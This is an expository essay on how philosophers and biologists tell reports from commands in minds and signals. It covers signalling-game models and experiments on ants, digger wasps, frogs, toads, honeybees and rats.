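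Ward finds that existing accounts of representation suit beliefs and perceptions much better than motives. One account says that a representation tracks something in the world, but a desire for a new roof does not track a roof, since the roof may not exist. Another says that a representation stands in for a thing when we reason about it, as a mental model of a suitcase does when we plan how to pack, but it is less clear what an imperative state would stand in for. A third requires a representation to be independent of the stimulus, as when someone thinks of a bagel with none in front of her or recognises one in different lights. This account, too, concerns the causes of a state rather than its effects.

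The philosopher Carolyn Price (2001) discusses imperative states, and on one reading she holds that a system represents goals if its movements serve different functions on different occasions. People raise an arm to wave or to shade their eyes, so we have to mention the person's goal to explain why raising it was appropriate. Ward objects that a bacterium's tail also meets this condition, however simple the machinery inside, because it moves the bacterium towards food on one occasion and away from danger on another. On a second reading, Price also requires that a different state produce the movement on each occasion. That avoids the objection, but it excludes an animal that has a navigation system it uses only to return to its birthplace to mate. If the same state made the animal swim in water and fly in air, always towards its birthplace, Ward thinks the state could well represent the destination.

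Her own answer generalises this case. An imperative state is a representation if and only if it makes a specific causal contribution to an outcome and could bring that outcome about through different behaviours. A person who intends to get the last ingredient for dinner might go to a shop, ask a neighbour or look in the garden, depending on the circumstances. Her intention explains why she would get the ingredient in all these circumstances, which no single chain of movements could explain. "Specific" means roughly that small changes in the state would produce corresponding changes in the outcome. The brain activity that keeps someone upright contributes to throwing a ball, but it doesn't represent throwing, because it contributes in the same way to many other actions. The alternative behaviours need never occur, so a state that has always produced the same grasp still counts as a representation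 if it would produce a different grasp after the loss of a finger.

The obvious difficulty is how to count behaviours. A heart can beat 80 or 90 times a minute, and if those are two behaviours, the heart has two ways of moving oxygen. Ward considers counting behaviours according to the purposes of the explanation, but then a state might be a representation for one scientist and not for another. She also considers counting two behaviours as different only if the system that uses the state treats them differently, which risks circularity. She leaves the problem open, and notes that accounts of perception face it too, since we can divide stimuli just as finely. Some cases are still clear, but the ant may not be one of them. It is hard to say whether carrying a corpse around a pebble is a different behaviour from carrying it over the pebble.

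A state can be tied to an outcome without being tied to a particular movement, so Ward's condition need not contradict the idea that the hen's food call is a command because it is tied to one response. The call brings the chicks to the food whether they run straight there or go round a bucket. A decoupled belief, such as the belief that there is an umbrella in the closet, is tied to neither a movement nor an outcome. A desire is tied to an outcome but not to any particular means of achieving it, which is the independence that premise 3 of the argument from practical reasoning requires of desires.

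Her account also makes the contrast between drives and preferences less sharp. Thirst is a trigger if all it can do is make an animal lower its head and lap. But it represents getting water, even if it is also an unpleasant feeling, when it can lead the animal to walk to a stream, dig in a dry river bed or lick dew from leaves, depending on what is available. Papineau can complete his reply about the sex drive in the same way, since that drive represents its external target in any animal that can pursue the target in several ways.

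But representing a goal in this sense doesn't make an animal a reasoner. The creature with the table of responses has a state of wanting coffee that leads it to press button 3 in the kitchen and other buttons elsewhere. Changing that state to wanting heat would change the outcome from coffee to heat. The state therefore meets Ward's condition and represents coffee as the goal, although the creature has no belief about what any button does.

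## Telling a report from an order in simple signals

A message that always follows one state of the world and always leads to one action could be a report of that state or an order to perform that action. In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis described a simple game in which both readings are equally good. Philosophers have since extended the game to find out what would distinguish a report from an order. Their models do not require the players to have beliefs or desires, so the models can explain this difference without assuming it.

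### Lewis's game

The game has two players. The sender can see the world but can only send messages, while the receiver can act but sees only the messages. The world is in one of two states, w1 or w2. The sender has two messages, m1 and m2, and the receiver has two acts, α1 and α2. Both players get 1 if the receiver does α1 in w1 or α2 in w2, and 0 otherwise.

In *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*, Planer and Godfrey-Smith (2020) retell Lewis's example of Paul Revere's lantern code. The sexton of a Boston church hangs one lantern in the tower if the British are coming by land and two if they are coming by sea. Revere sees the lanterns and prepares the defences.

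The sender has four possible strategies, since it can send either message in each state, and the receiver also has four. Of the 16 combinations, two succeed every time, and Lewis called these *signalling systems*. In one, the sender uses m1 for w1 and m2 for w2, and the receiver answers m1 with α1 and m2 with α2. In the other, the two messages are swapped. Two combinations always fail, and the remaining twelve succeed half the time, because the sender ignores the state or the receiver ignores the message.

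Lewis's players were rational and had many beliefs about each other. Brian Skyrms later showed that natural selection or trial and error could replace rational choice. Skyrms writes in *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games* that almost every starting population evolves a signalling system if the two states are equally likely. But if w1 occurs 90% of the time, receivers who ignore the messages and always do α1 succeed 90% of the time, and a population can get stuck in that pattern. Skyrms had once called the emergence of meaning a moral certainty, and he admits he was wrong.

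Suppose a population has settled on the first signalling system. The sender sends m1 in w1 and never in w2, and the receiver does α1 after m1 and never after m2. "The state is w1" fits every use of m1, and so does "Do α1". A single lantern could mean "They are coming by land" or "Prepare for an attack by land", and the way the two men use it fits both readings equally well.

Skyrms measures the information in a signal by how it changes probabilities. *A model of interaction semantics* (2020) notes that a message therefore has one information content for states and another for acts. A message that changes the probability of a state or act from p to q carries log2(q/p) bits of information about it. When the states are equally likely, m1 raises the probabilities of both state w1 and act α1 from 1/2 to 1, so it carries log2(2) = 1 bit about the state and 1 bit about the act.

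Bits measure how much information a signal carries, not what it means. The signals m1 and m2 each carry 1 bit about the state but indicate different states. Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao add that a signal can carry information in Skyrms's sense even if nobody uses it to coordinate action with the world. They also describe an approach, close to Millikan's treatment of animal signals, based on the consequences that keep a signal in use. This doesn't distinguish a report from an order in this game either. The players keep using m1 because α1 follows it and because α1 succeeds in w1.

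The problem also arises inside a single organism. Planer and Godfrey-Smith point out that the path from an animal's senses to its muscles can have the same structure as Lewis's game, and that memory can be a message from an animal to its later self. If an inner state occurs only in w1 and leads only to α1, it carries 1 bit about each, just as m1 does. An ant responds to a corpse in roughly this way, so we would have no reason to call its inner state a belief rather than a command.

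Planer and Godfrey-Smith also warn that brains may only partly fit the sender-receiver game. What happens before or after an inner state does not always count as its sender or receiver. Neurons also do much more than pass messages along, since they create new patterns of activity.

### Letting one side deliberate

Lewis suggested that a signal is a report if the receiver has more discretion than the sender, and an order if the sender has more. He also allowed for neutral signals, which fit both descriptions.

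Simon Huttegger (2007), in *Evolutionary Explanations of Indicatives and Imperatives*, built this idea into a game. By "deliberation" he means any processing of information that leads to an output, such as a decision, and he allows that even a cell might do it. A message is an order if the sender has to deliberate and the receiver must not, and a report if these roles are reversed. For example, a doctor usually works out what is wrong and then tells the patient what to do.

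California ground squirrels have one alarm call for predators in the air and another for predators on the ground, but they sometimes give the aerial call when a ground predator is close and the ground call when a hawk is far away. Huttegger suggests that the calls make more sense as an order and a report. The aerial call would be an order to run for the holes at once, because the danger is close. The ground call would be a report of distant danger, which leaves the other squirrels time to gather more information and decide what to do.

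In Huttegger's game, each player also chooses whether to deliberate. In state w1, the players get a payoff of 1 only if the sender deliberates, the receiver does not, and the receiver does act α1. In state w2, they get 1 only if the receiver deliberates, the sender does not, and the receiver does act α2. Each player now has 16 strategies. Only two of the 256 combinations succeed in both states, and in his simulations the population always evolved one of these two.

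He then relaxed the rules, so that the players got half the payoff if the act was right but the wrong player had deliberated. About 80% of populations still evolved one of the two best combinations. In the rest, either the sender always deliberated or the receiver always did, so by Huttegger's criterion these populations used only orders or only reports. The distinction matters less as the penalty for having the wrong player deliberate shrinks. If it makes no difference who deliberates, the game is the same as Lewis's.

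These results show that a population can learn to divide up the deliberation when circumstances reward a particular division, but not that the messages differ in content. *Marking Indicatives and Imperatives* (Chen, 2025) reports Kevin Zollman's 2011 objection that a report should carry perfect information about the state but not about the act, while an order should do the reverse. In Huttegger's solutions, each message carries 1 bit about the state and 1 bit about the act.

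Huttegger's receiver deliberates after m2 but always ends up doing α2. In Chen's illustration, α2 is climbing a tree, and the receiver deliberates about which tree would be sturdy and tall enough. Climbing the oak and climbing the elm count as the same act in the model, so the deliberation has no visible result. If they counted as different acts, the message would leave open which one the receiver would do.

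Franke (2012) argues in *On assertoric and directive signals and the evolution of dynamic meaning* that models should instead use the criteria linguists use to distinguish clause types across languages. Linguists identify the imperatives of an unfamiliar language without finding out who deliberated. A sentence's grammatical form can also fail to match who deliberates. "Pick a card" is an order, but it leaves the choice to the hearer, and "The house is on fire" is a report that calls for little thought. This is a good objection to Huttegger's criterion as an account of grammatical mood. But Huttegger also had animal signals in mind, and Chen notes that the objection does not straightforwardly apply to them. It has even less force against an account of inner states, which can play different roles without having a grammar.

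### One sender and two receivers

Zollman's own model adds a second receiver, and the two receivers must act differently. For example, a lookout might sit behind two rowers, with Anna on the left side of the boat and Ben on the right. If there is a rock ahead on the left (w1), Anna should pull (α1) and Ben should hold his oar still (α2), so that the boat turns right. If the rock is on the right (w2), Anna should hold and Ben should pull. The rowers can't see the rocks, but the lookout can tap each of them on the shoulder once (m1) or twice (m2).

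(Chen's summary of the model gives the same pair of acts as correct in both states. This is evidently a slip. Anna would always pull and Ben would always hold, so they would need no signals, and the solutions that Chen goes on to describe would fail in w2.)

The lookout and the rowers could use either of two kinds of code:

| | Rock on the left | Rock on the right | Response to one tap |
|---|---|---|---|
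| Report code | One tap for each rower | Two taps for each rower | Anna pulls, Ben holds |
| Order code | One tap for Anna, two for Ben | Two taps for Anna, one for Ben | Whoever feels it pulls |

In the report code, one tap means the rock is on the left, and each rower has to respond in the way that suits their side of the boat. In the order code, one tap means "pull" and two taps mean "hold", and the lookout has to work out which signal to send each rower.

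Zollman's criterion averages the information over the two receivers. Suppose that rocks are equally likely on either side, and that we learn that the lookout tapped a rower once, but not which rower. In the report code, the probability that the rock is on the left rises from 1/2 to 1, so the tap carries 1 bit about the state. The probability that the rower will pull stays at 1/2, because Anna would pull and Ben would hold, so the tap carries log2(1) = 0 bits about the act. In the order code, the rower will certainly pull, so the tap carries 1 bit about the act. But the rock is on the left if the rower is Anna and on the right if it is Ben, so the tap carries 0 bits about the state.

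| | State, rower unknown | Act, rower unknown | State, rower known | Act, rower known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report code | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Order code | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The zeros disappear once we know which rower the lookout tapped. If it was Anna, then in both codes one tap means that the rock is on the left and that she will pull. She feels the same taps and makes the same strokes in both codes, and only Ben's taps differ. Whether Anna has received a report or an order therefore depends on how the lookout signals to Ben.

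This result is reasonable because a single receiver who always responds to a message in the same way can't show us whether the message is tied to one act. We have to consider what else the same message can lead to. The two receivers could also be two systems inside one animal. The sight of Papineau's fruit tree, which can lead to climbing or to resting in the shade, would then work like the tap in the report code.

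### Messages with a marker

In Zollman's solutions, the messages are either all reports or all orders. People use both, even about the same state of affairs, as in Chen's examples "The door is closed" and "Close the door", which differ in form. Many languages, though not all, have special markers for imperatives. Messages in Huttegger's and Zollman's games have no parts, so they can't contain such a marker.

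Chen's game has one sender and one receiver, and the world varies in three ways, which he labels A, B and C. The sender observes A and B, while the receiver observes C and the sender's message. As an illustration, suppose that a woman can walk home by the left-hand road or the right-hand road, and that her cousin is on one of them. A friend who can see him sends her a message. The friend sees whether the cousin is ill or well (A) and which road he is on (B). Only the woman knows whether she wants to meet him or avoid him (C). If he is ill, she should go to him whatever she wants, but otherwise she should do as she likes. With these labels, Chen's payoff table gives the following correct acts:

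| What the friend sees | She wants to meet him (c1) | She wants to avoid him (c2) |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, on the left (a1, b1) | Go left | Go left |
| Ill, on the right (a1, b2) | Go right | Go right |
| Well, on the left (a2, b1) | Go left | Go right |
| Well, on the right (a2, b2) | Go right | Go left |

The woman has to consult her own wishes only in the last two rows. No two rows are the same, so the friend needs a different message for each. A message combines n1 or n2 with m1 or m2, so there are exactly four. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to assign them to the rows, and each works perfectly if the woman responds correctly.

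In 8 of these 24 solutions, each part of the message always corresponds to the same fact. For example, n1 might go with illness and n2 with health, while m1 goes with the left-hand road and m2 with the right. Then n1 m1 amounts to "Go left", and n2 m1 amounts to "He's on the left". The messages share m1 and differ in the part that marks whether the woman needs to consult her own wishes. There are eight such solutions (2 × 2 × 2) because either part can be the marker and each part can use its two forms either way round.

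In the other 16 solutions, at least one part has no constant meaning. In Chen's example, n1 and n2 still separate illness from health, but m1 goes with the left-hand road after n1 and the right-hand road after n2. Eight of the 16 have a marker like this but no constant way of referring to the road. In the other eight, neither part by itself shows whether the woman needs to consult her wishes.

Chen simulated players who learn by reinforcement. In the usual version of this method, the sender has an urn for each situation it can observe, and the balls in each urn stand for messages. It draws a ball, sends that message and puts the ball back. The receiver has an urn for each thing it can observe, with balls that stand for acts, and chooses an act in the same way. If the act is correct, each player adds another ball of the kind it drew, which makes the same choice more likely next time. If the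 act is wrong, nothing changes. Among players who reached one of the 24 perfect solutions, about a third ended with clean marking.

Chen explains this by the number of solutions, since 8/24 is a third. Players can therefore learn clean marking, but this kind of learning doesn't favour it. We should expect this if players have a separate urn for each complete message, because they then treat n1 m1 and n2 m1 as unrelated. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) describes a similar weakness in earlier models, whose receivers lose the information from every part of a message when they lose it from one. In its new models, receivers learn from the parts themselves. Such receivers might favour clean marking, since what they learned about m1 from orders would help them understand reports.

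Chen considers the objection that all the messages in his game are reports. On this reading, n1 means that the cousin is ill. He accepts the reading as legitimate and claims only that it is also plausible to treat n1 as marking an order. He suggests that the objection would be less attractive if the receiver first had to choose whether to consult C.

The information in the messages partly supports the objection. In the clean code above, n1 m1 raises the probability that the woman will go left from 1/2 to 1, so it carries 1 bit about the act. After n2 m1, she is still equally likely to go either way, so that message carries 0 bits about the act. But every message identifies which of four possible things the friend saw, so it carries log2(4) = 2 bits about the state. Chen's orders therefore carry as much information about the state as his reports do, whereas Zollman's orders carry none until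 we know who received them. Because n1 m1 both describes the state and directs the act, it is more like a pushmi-pullyu signal than a pure order. Chen's marker separates messages that are tied to one act from messages that are not. That distinction is closer to the one between coupled states and decoupled beliefs than to the one between desires and beliefs.

### What the receiver adds

The message n2 m1 carries 0 bits about the act only while we don't know what the woman wants. If we know that she wants to meet her cousin, we know that she will go left, and the message carries 1 bit. The same thing happened in the boat when we learned which rower had felt the tap. In both games, a report leaves the act open because the receiver combines it with something else before acting, Anna with her position in the boat and the woman with her wishes. Huttegger's receiver also adds something to the report,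 but this can't change which of the two acts it performs, so his reports carry as much information about the act as his orders do.

The receiver can add something other than a desire. Anna's position is a fact about her, and C in Chen's game can be anything that the receiver observes and the sender does not. A system could therefore use reports without representing any goals. It does not need beliefs about outcomes either, since the woman could follow a table of responses, as a creature in the ten rooms could.

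A creature can therefore have inner reports without being able to reason about means and ends. But if a woman wanted to avoid her cousin and the only message she could receive about him were "Go left", she could not use it to decide to go right.

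## Ants, frogs and bees: how tight the coupling is

Philosophers usually illustrate coupled states with real animals, such as the ant that carries corpses out of the nest or the bee that follows a dance. Biologists have tested most of these examples, and some of the animals behave more flexibly than they do in the stories. But an animal can vary its behaviour a good deal and still have only coupled states.

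### Ants and oleic acid

In *Chemical Releasers of Necrophoric Behavior in Ants*, Wilson, Durlach and Roth (1958) studied captive colonies of the harvester ant *Pogonomyrmex badius*. They soaked dead ants in acetone, daubed the extract on a square of filter paper, and put it near the nest entrance with five untreated squares. In each of three trials, the first workers to find the treated square picked it up within five minutes and took it to the colony's refuse pile. Workers did the same with daubed seeds, which they would normally ignore or store, and with daubed live ants. The live ants let their nestmates carry them out, then walked back to the nest and were carried out again, a cycle that sometimes continued for an hour or two.

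The smell mattered much more than the body. When the researchers left corpses in acetone for one to three weeks and then dried them, workers licked and chewed the corpses instead of removing them. The researchers then daubed extract back onto one of these corpses, and the same workers carried it straight to the refuse pile. Of the pure chemicals the researchers tried on paper, only oleic acid produced this response, which they report it did "invariably".

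Gordon (1983), in *Dependence of Necrophoric Response to Oleic Acid on Social Context*, got a different result with the same species. In each of 22 trials across four colonies, she put out five papers treated with oleic acid and five plain ones. Workers took 45% of the treated papers to the refuse pile, but 49% into the nest, as if the papers were food. They left the other 6% in place.

Where the ants took the treated papers depended on what the colony was doing. They usually carried them to the refuse pile when many of the ants outside were working on the pile or maintaining the nest, and into the nest when many were feeding, or standing together and grooming.

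Workers took longer to move the plain papers than those with oleic acid, 38 minutes on average against 15, but they always took the plain ones to the refuse pile. So in Gordon's colonies, oleic acid made ants move a paper sooner but made them less likely to take it to the refuse pile.

Gordon also tried to repeat the result with live ants. In each of 15 trials she chilled a worker, put a drop of oleic acid on it and returned it to the colony. Nestmates carried it to the refuse pile only twice. In the other 13 trials the ant revived, and its nestmates felt it with their antennae and left it alone. The colony's activity explains only part of this. Ants doing refuse or maintenance work outnumbered those feeding or grooming in eight of the 15 trials, and nestmates removed the treated ant in two of those eight. The substance may also have mattered, because Wilson and colleagues describe daubing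 live ants with corpse extract, while Gordon used pure oleic acid.

*Decoupled Representation* is therefore wrong to call the response inevitable. But Gordon's results don't show that ants have beliefs about corpses. She suggests that an ant treats a scented object according to the job it is already doing, so a refuse worker carries it out and a forager carries it in. She had no obvious explanation for the grooming ants. She counted the ants doing each job but did not follow individuals, so the ants that carried papers out may not have been the ones that carried papers in. If an ant's job depends on its age or size, each ant could have one fixed response while the colony looked flexible.

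Suppose the same ant does carry the acid out one day and bring it in the next. We could still explain this with a more specific trigger, such as "acid, while on refuse duty", just as we could with the vervets and their eagles. Papineau's test rules out that explanation if being on refuse duty counts as a motive, but a table with two entries would pass his test.

The ants also differ from the woman with a body in the next room, who believes the same thing whether she rings the police or fetches a carpet. A forager that takes the paper in as food isn't treating it as a corpse at all, so it isn't making a different use of the fact that there is a corpse. If the forager and the refuse worker share a state, it registers something much vaguer, perhaps that there is something here to pick up, and such a state is already close to an instruction to pick it up.

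### The wasp that repeats itself

The digger wasp *Sphex* has an even greater reputation for rigidity than the ant. The wasp brings a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance, goes inside, comes out and drags the cricket in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and goes in to look again. According to the story, she will repeat this for as long as the experimenter keeps moving the cricket.

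Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traces the anecdote to an 1879 report by the French naturalist Henri Fabre. It reached philosophers through a 1963 book on the brain by Wooldridge, an engineer, and then through Daniel Dennett and Douglas Hofstadter. Sterelny and Millikan have both repeated it. Yet Fabre also found a second colony in which the wasps soon adapted. In the same paragraph as the story, Wooldridge's likely source also described an American wasp that eventually dragged her prey straight in, but Wooldridge left that out.

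Keijzer collects the later tests, in which wasps varied widely:

| Observer | Wasp | Repeats before the wasp dragged the prey straight in |
|---|---|---|
| Fabre, first colony | *Sphex flavipennis* | 40 in one wasp, which never dragged it straight in |
| Fabre, second colony | *Sphex flavipennis* | 2 or 3 in the first wasp |
| George and Elizabeth Peckham | *Sphex ichneumonea* | About 4 to 7 |
| Baerends | *Ammophila adriaansei* | Up to 20 |
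| Teschner | *Ammophila sabulosa* | At most 3 or 4 |

Jane Brockmann's 1985 study is the most systematic test. She moved the prey up to 15 times for each of 31 wasps. Twelve went back inside every time, ten broke out of the loop, five gave up looking for the prey, and four did not finish for other reasons. Going back inside may also be useful. Some wasps use the burrow to turn round, and Brockmann thinks the routine helps prevent prey from getting stuck in the entrance.

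Neither outcome is much evidence for or against decoupling. If a wasp skips the visit after four attempts, a simple learning rule could have changed its routine without the wasp having any beliefs about burrows. A wasp that never skips the visit might still have decoupled beliefs about other things.

The wasp *Ammophila adriaansei* looks after several nests at once and visits each one without carrying prey before bringing more food. Baerends used artificial nests whose contents he could change, and found that this visit determined how many caterpillars the wasp brought later that day and even the next day. She evidently keeps a record of a nest she can no longer see. In these experiments, though, the record affects only how much food she brings. Sterelny would count a state with that single function as coupled, however long it lasts.

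### Frogs with crossed connections

The evidence from frogs is better because it concerns the pathways inside the animal as well as its behaviour. Each eye normally sends fibres to the opposite side of the midbrain, to a structure called the *optic tectum*. The left tectum therefore receives signals from the right eye, and it directs movements towards things on the right.

David Ingle removed the tectum on one side of the frog's brain, and the cut fibres from the eye grew back to the remaining tectum, on the same side as that eye. *Two Visual Systems in the Frog* (1973) reports that these frogs then turned the wrong way when they saw food or a threat through that eye. If a worm was on the left, the frog snapped at the matching position on the right. But the same frogs correctly located stationary barriers.

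Goodale and Humphrey (1998), in *The objects of action and perception*, add that the frogs jumped towards a looming threat instead of away from it. But the frogs walked round a barrier normally, even when its edge was in the part of the visual field where they snapped the wrong way. They could do this because the operation had left intact the fibres that run from the eye to the *pretectum*, an area just in front of the tectum. Other experiments, in which researchers damaged the pretectum, showed that it is critical for getting round barriers.

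If a frog guided all its actions by one record of where things are, a mistake in the record would affect all of them. Somebody who wrongly believes the door is on her left will walk left to leave, point left if a guest asks the way out, and push a chair to the left to block the door. Ingle's frogs, by contrast, snapped as if things in a given direction were on the right, but walked as if things in that same direction were on the left. Goodale and Humphrey conclude that it makes no sense to suppose a single visual representation guides both actions.

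It also matters that Ingle rerouted the input from the eye, because any general record that relied on this input should have misled the frog in everything it did. Damage near the muscles, by contrast, can spoil one action and spare the rest, whatever the animal's records are like. A woman with a broken arm, for example, may be unable to open the door but still know where it is.

The experiment has two limits. Snapping and fleeing went wrong together, so it shows that both are separate from avoiding barriers, but not that they are separate from each other. The result would be the same if the frog used a single record of where moving things are, both to attack small ones and to escape from large ones. The food and threats also moved while the barriers stood still, so the frog may have one record for moving things and another for stationary ones, each with several uses. Goodale and Humphrey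 cite later work suggesting that amphibians have five or more visual networks, each with its own inputs from the eye and its own set of movements, which makes such broad records less likely.

The networks do work together, and two coupled states can evidently shape one movement. Ingle, in *Depth vision in monocular frogs* (1972), mentions an earlier result in which a frog chasing a worm that it saw only with one eye went round a barrier that it saw with the other.

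Goodale and Milner, in *One brain*, report good evidence that animals "from frogs to gerbils" have independent visual pathways for different movements. People seem to have separate pathways too. Goodale and Humphrey describe a patient, RV, with damage towards the back of the brain on both sides. She could easily tell small, irregular shapes apart, but she often put her finger and thumb in the wrong places when she tried to pick them up. On their account, people have one visual system that controls movements and another that is linked to memory, planning and communication rather than to any particular movement. If damage can impair one pathway and spare the others, that is therefore strong evidence that the pathway is coupled, but whether the animal also has decoupled beliefs depends on what else is in its brain.

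### What toads know about fences

In *Do Toads Plan Routes?*, Collett (1982) tested whether the toad *Bufo viridis* has something more like a belief. He put live mealworms behind a fence of thin upright posts, and toads often walked round the end of the fence to reach them. When he added screens that hid the worms after the toad had taken a step or two, the toad still turned roughly towards them at the end of its detour. How far it walked and turned depended on whether the worms had been 10 or 22 centimetres behind the fence, so the toad was using a record of the distance to something it could no longer see.

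Collett then put a second fence behind the first. When only the front fence had a gap, toads headed for the gap in about half the trials, although the rear fence blocked the way beyond it. When he joined the ends of the two fences with more posts, so that the gap led into something close to a cage, toads headed for it just as often.

The toads had noticed the rear fence. In one arrangement the front fence had two gaps, and the rear fence had one gap, directly behind one of them. The worms lay between the fences, so the rear gap was no help in reaching them. In 68% of trials the toads still went for the front gap that lined up with the rear one, and in only 9% for the other front gap. In the rest they aimed directly at the worms.

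Collett proposes that each feature of a gap, such as its width or closeness to the prey, adds to its attraction, and that the toad heads for the most attractive gap. He found no sign that toads could work out whether a route would get them to the prey. They register several particular facts and use them together to guide one movement, but they seem to lack the belief that practical reasoning needs, "If I go through that gap, I can reach the worm".

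Toads also rarely go round a hole that is too wide to jump. They usually stop at the edge or turn away, even when they can see a clear path beside it. If a toad could use the sight of a clear path for any purpose, we would expect it to take the path.

### Bees that start from the wrong place

A honeybee that has found food returns to the hive and performs a *waggle dance*, which indicates the food's direction and distance. Millikan allows that recruits, the bees that follow the dance, may mark the place on an inner map. But she assumes that the mark serves only to send the bee there, in which case it is a pushmi-pullyu state even though it is part of a map.

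Researchers had assumed that bees could navigate accurately only from their hive to a chosen target (Freie Universität Berlin, 2023). A recruit would then need no map, because the dance could work as a flying instruction such as "400 metres east". Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Honey bees infer source location from the dances of returning foragers*. They took recruits that had followed a dance but had never been to the feeder, and released them far from the hive before they could carry out the instruction (Chinese Academy of Sciences).

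Suppose, with invented numbers, that the food is 400 metres east of the hive and the researchers release a recruit 300 metres north of the hive. If she has only the instruction, she will fly 400 metres east and search there, 300 metres north of the food. If she has worked out where the food is, her search should drift south towards it.

An earlier preprint, *Honey Bees Extract Map Coordinates from the Dance*, reports radar tracks of such flights. The bees first flew fairly straight and then searched along a winding path. The release site affected both parts. Their searches tended towards the true location of the food and away from where the flying instruction alone would have taken them. In the published paper, Wang and colleagues conclude that the dance gives a recruit two messages, a flying instruction and a location she can approach from anywhere in territory she knows.

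Researchers who doubt that insects have maps can explain much of this with separate memories. Suppose that the recruit recognises the skyline at the release site from earlier trips and remembers that the hive is 300 metres south of there. If she adds the dance's instruction to fly 400 metres east from the hive, she gets the direction of the food and its distance, √(300² + 400²) = 500 metres. She doesn't need a single map that shows the hive, the food and the release site. Wang and colleagues call a representation a map if it allows an animal to set a course between any two places on it. The doubters could say that the bees have shown only that they can set a course to the food and to the hive.

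The dispute over maps doesn't matter much for Millikan's claim, because on either explanation the recruit can reach the food from places the dancer never started from, so her state is not tied to a particular flight path. But it may still be tied to one outcome, getting to the food, as the hen's call is. A bee could have a detailed map and still use each nectar mark on it only as a destination. The displacement experiments therefore don't refute Millikan's assumption, but they make it a much stronger claim than it was when the dance seemed to be a simple flying instruction.

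A newer study comes closer to showing a second use. Wang, Chen and Menzel (2025), in *Waggle-dance-recruited honeybees expect landscape structure*, used radar to follow experienced foragers that had never visited the area around the feeder. They asked whether recruits expect to meet prominent landmarks that had guided the dancer, and concluded that recruits do expect structure in the landscape. If so, a bee uses the dance to anticipate what she will find on the way as well as to learn where to go. This looks like an inference from one fact to another, but so far it serves the same trip.

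A better test would give recruits a reason to stay away. Suppose bees learned that one patch of their territory was dangerous, then followed a dance for food in that patch, at a distance and direction they had never flown from the hive. If a recruit stayed home because of where the food was, it would be treating the location as a reason not to go, which it could not do if the dance were simply a command to go there.

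Until somebody shows this, the bee is only a possible example of coupling. Ingle's frog is the best real animal to compare with the woman with the body in the next room. The frog's snapping and walking rely on separate information about where things are, while the woman can use one belief about the body for everything she does. The ant that always carries out corpses is still useful as an imaginary animal. The endlessly repeating wasp, however, misrepresents *Sphex*, and even if *Sphex* did behave that way, the repetition would be poor evidence of coupling.

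## Testing whether an animal acts for an outcome

The test proposed for honeybees, which would give them a reason to stay away from food, resembles experiments psychologists have run on rats since around 1980. The psychologists teach a rat to work for a particular food, make it dislike that food in a different place, and then check whether it still works for it.

Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson set out the reasoning behind these experiments in *The Intentionality of Animal Action* (1990). They held that we should explain an animal's action by its beliefs and desires only if experiments show that the action depends on both a belief about what it causes and a desire for that result. Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff objected that this neglected animals' evolutionary history and natural surroundings. In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (1995), Heyes and Dickinson replied that natural selection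 can fit a rigid response to an animal's usual surroundings so well that it looks rational. To tell such a response from a rational action, we have to put the animal where the usual response no longer works. They asked how, without such tests, we would know that a bee's map represents anything for the bee, and not just for the people studying it.

### Whether the action depends on its effect

One way to test for the belief is to reverse the effect of the action. Pigeons peck at a small light that regularly comes on before food arrives, although the pecking does nothing to produce it. Heyes and Dickinson describe a pigeon whose pecks began to cancel the food. At first it pecked at a high rate and got nothing, so the light was no longer a sign of food and the pecking died away. Once the bird stopped, food followed the light again and the pecking resumed. The pigeon went through two full cycles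 in 40 trials, and such cycles often continue indefinitely.

Allen and Bekoff suggested that an animal might keep a false belief about its action because it still gets food some of the time. In an experiment by Wayne Hershberger, for example, chicks kept walking toward a food bowl that moved away as they approached, and still got food about 30% of the time. The pigeon's cycles count against this suggestion. If the bird believed that pecking brought food, then food that arrived when it had not pecked should have weakened the belief, but this food restored the pecking.

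Rats do better on this test. In experiments that Papineau describes, Dickinson rewarded rats with food for pressing a lever, then added free food so that food came just as often when they did not press. The rats stopped pressing.

In an invented example, a pellet arrives in 5% of the seconds in which a rat presses and in none of the others, so pressing raises the chance of a pellet by 5 percentage points. If free pellets also arrive in 5% of the seconds in which the rat does not press, pressing no longer raises the chance. Food still follows pressing as often as before, so the rats must be sensitive to something besides how often food follows pressing.

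In Dickinson's next test, a brief flash of light came before each free pellet, and the rats did press the lever. This makes it unlikely that they hadn't pressed it earlier simply because the free food had made them full. Papineau thinks they judged that food had two separate causes, the lever and the flash.

Another possible explanation is that a rat waits at the food tray when free food may come at any moment, which leaves it less time to press. If a light signals the free food, the rat needs to go to the tray only when the light comes on and can press the rest of the time. Contingency tests, as psychologists call these experiments, therefore show that rats respond to whether pressing makes a difference, but they show less clearly that a rat represents food as the result of pressing.

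### Turning a rat against its reward

*Outcome devaluation* provides better evidence. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind whether or not they pressed. They then gave some rats an aversion to the earned food by making them ill after they ate it, and gave other rats an aversion to the free food in the same way. When the rats went back to the lever, those averse to the earned food pressed less.

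All the rats had been ill and had eaten both foods, so neither sickness in general nor a dislike of the whole situation explains the difference. The groups differed in whether pressing had produced the food that now disgusted them. The rats must have kept some record that linked pressing with that particular food.

The lever produced no food during this test. If it had, a rat with only a tendency to press would have pressed, tasted something disgusting, and pressed less afterward. It would have seemed to act on what it knew about the outcome when it had only just learned to avoid the lever. Without food, the illness can affect pressing only through what the rat already knows. Rats also press less when pressing stops producing food, but this affects both groups equally.

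Many laboratories now let the rat choose. In *Dynamic responses of striatal cholinergic interneurons control behavioral flexibility*, one lever had given rats food pellets and another had given them sucrose solution. The rats had an hour to fill up on one of these and then spent ten minutes with both levers and no rewards. On another day, they filled up on the other reward first. The score is

(presses for the valued reward − presses for the devalued reward) ÷ (all presses).

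A rat that presses 60 times for the reward it still wants and 20 times for the other scores (60 − 20)/80 = 0.5, while a rat that ignores the difference scores about 0.

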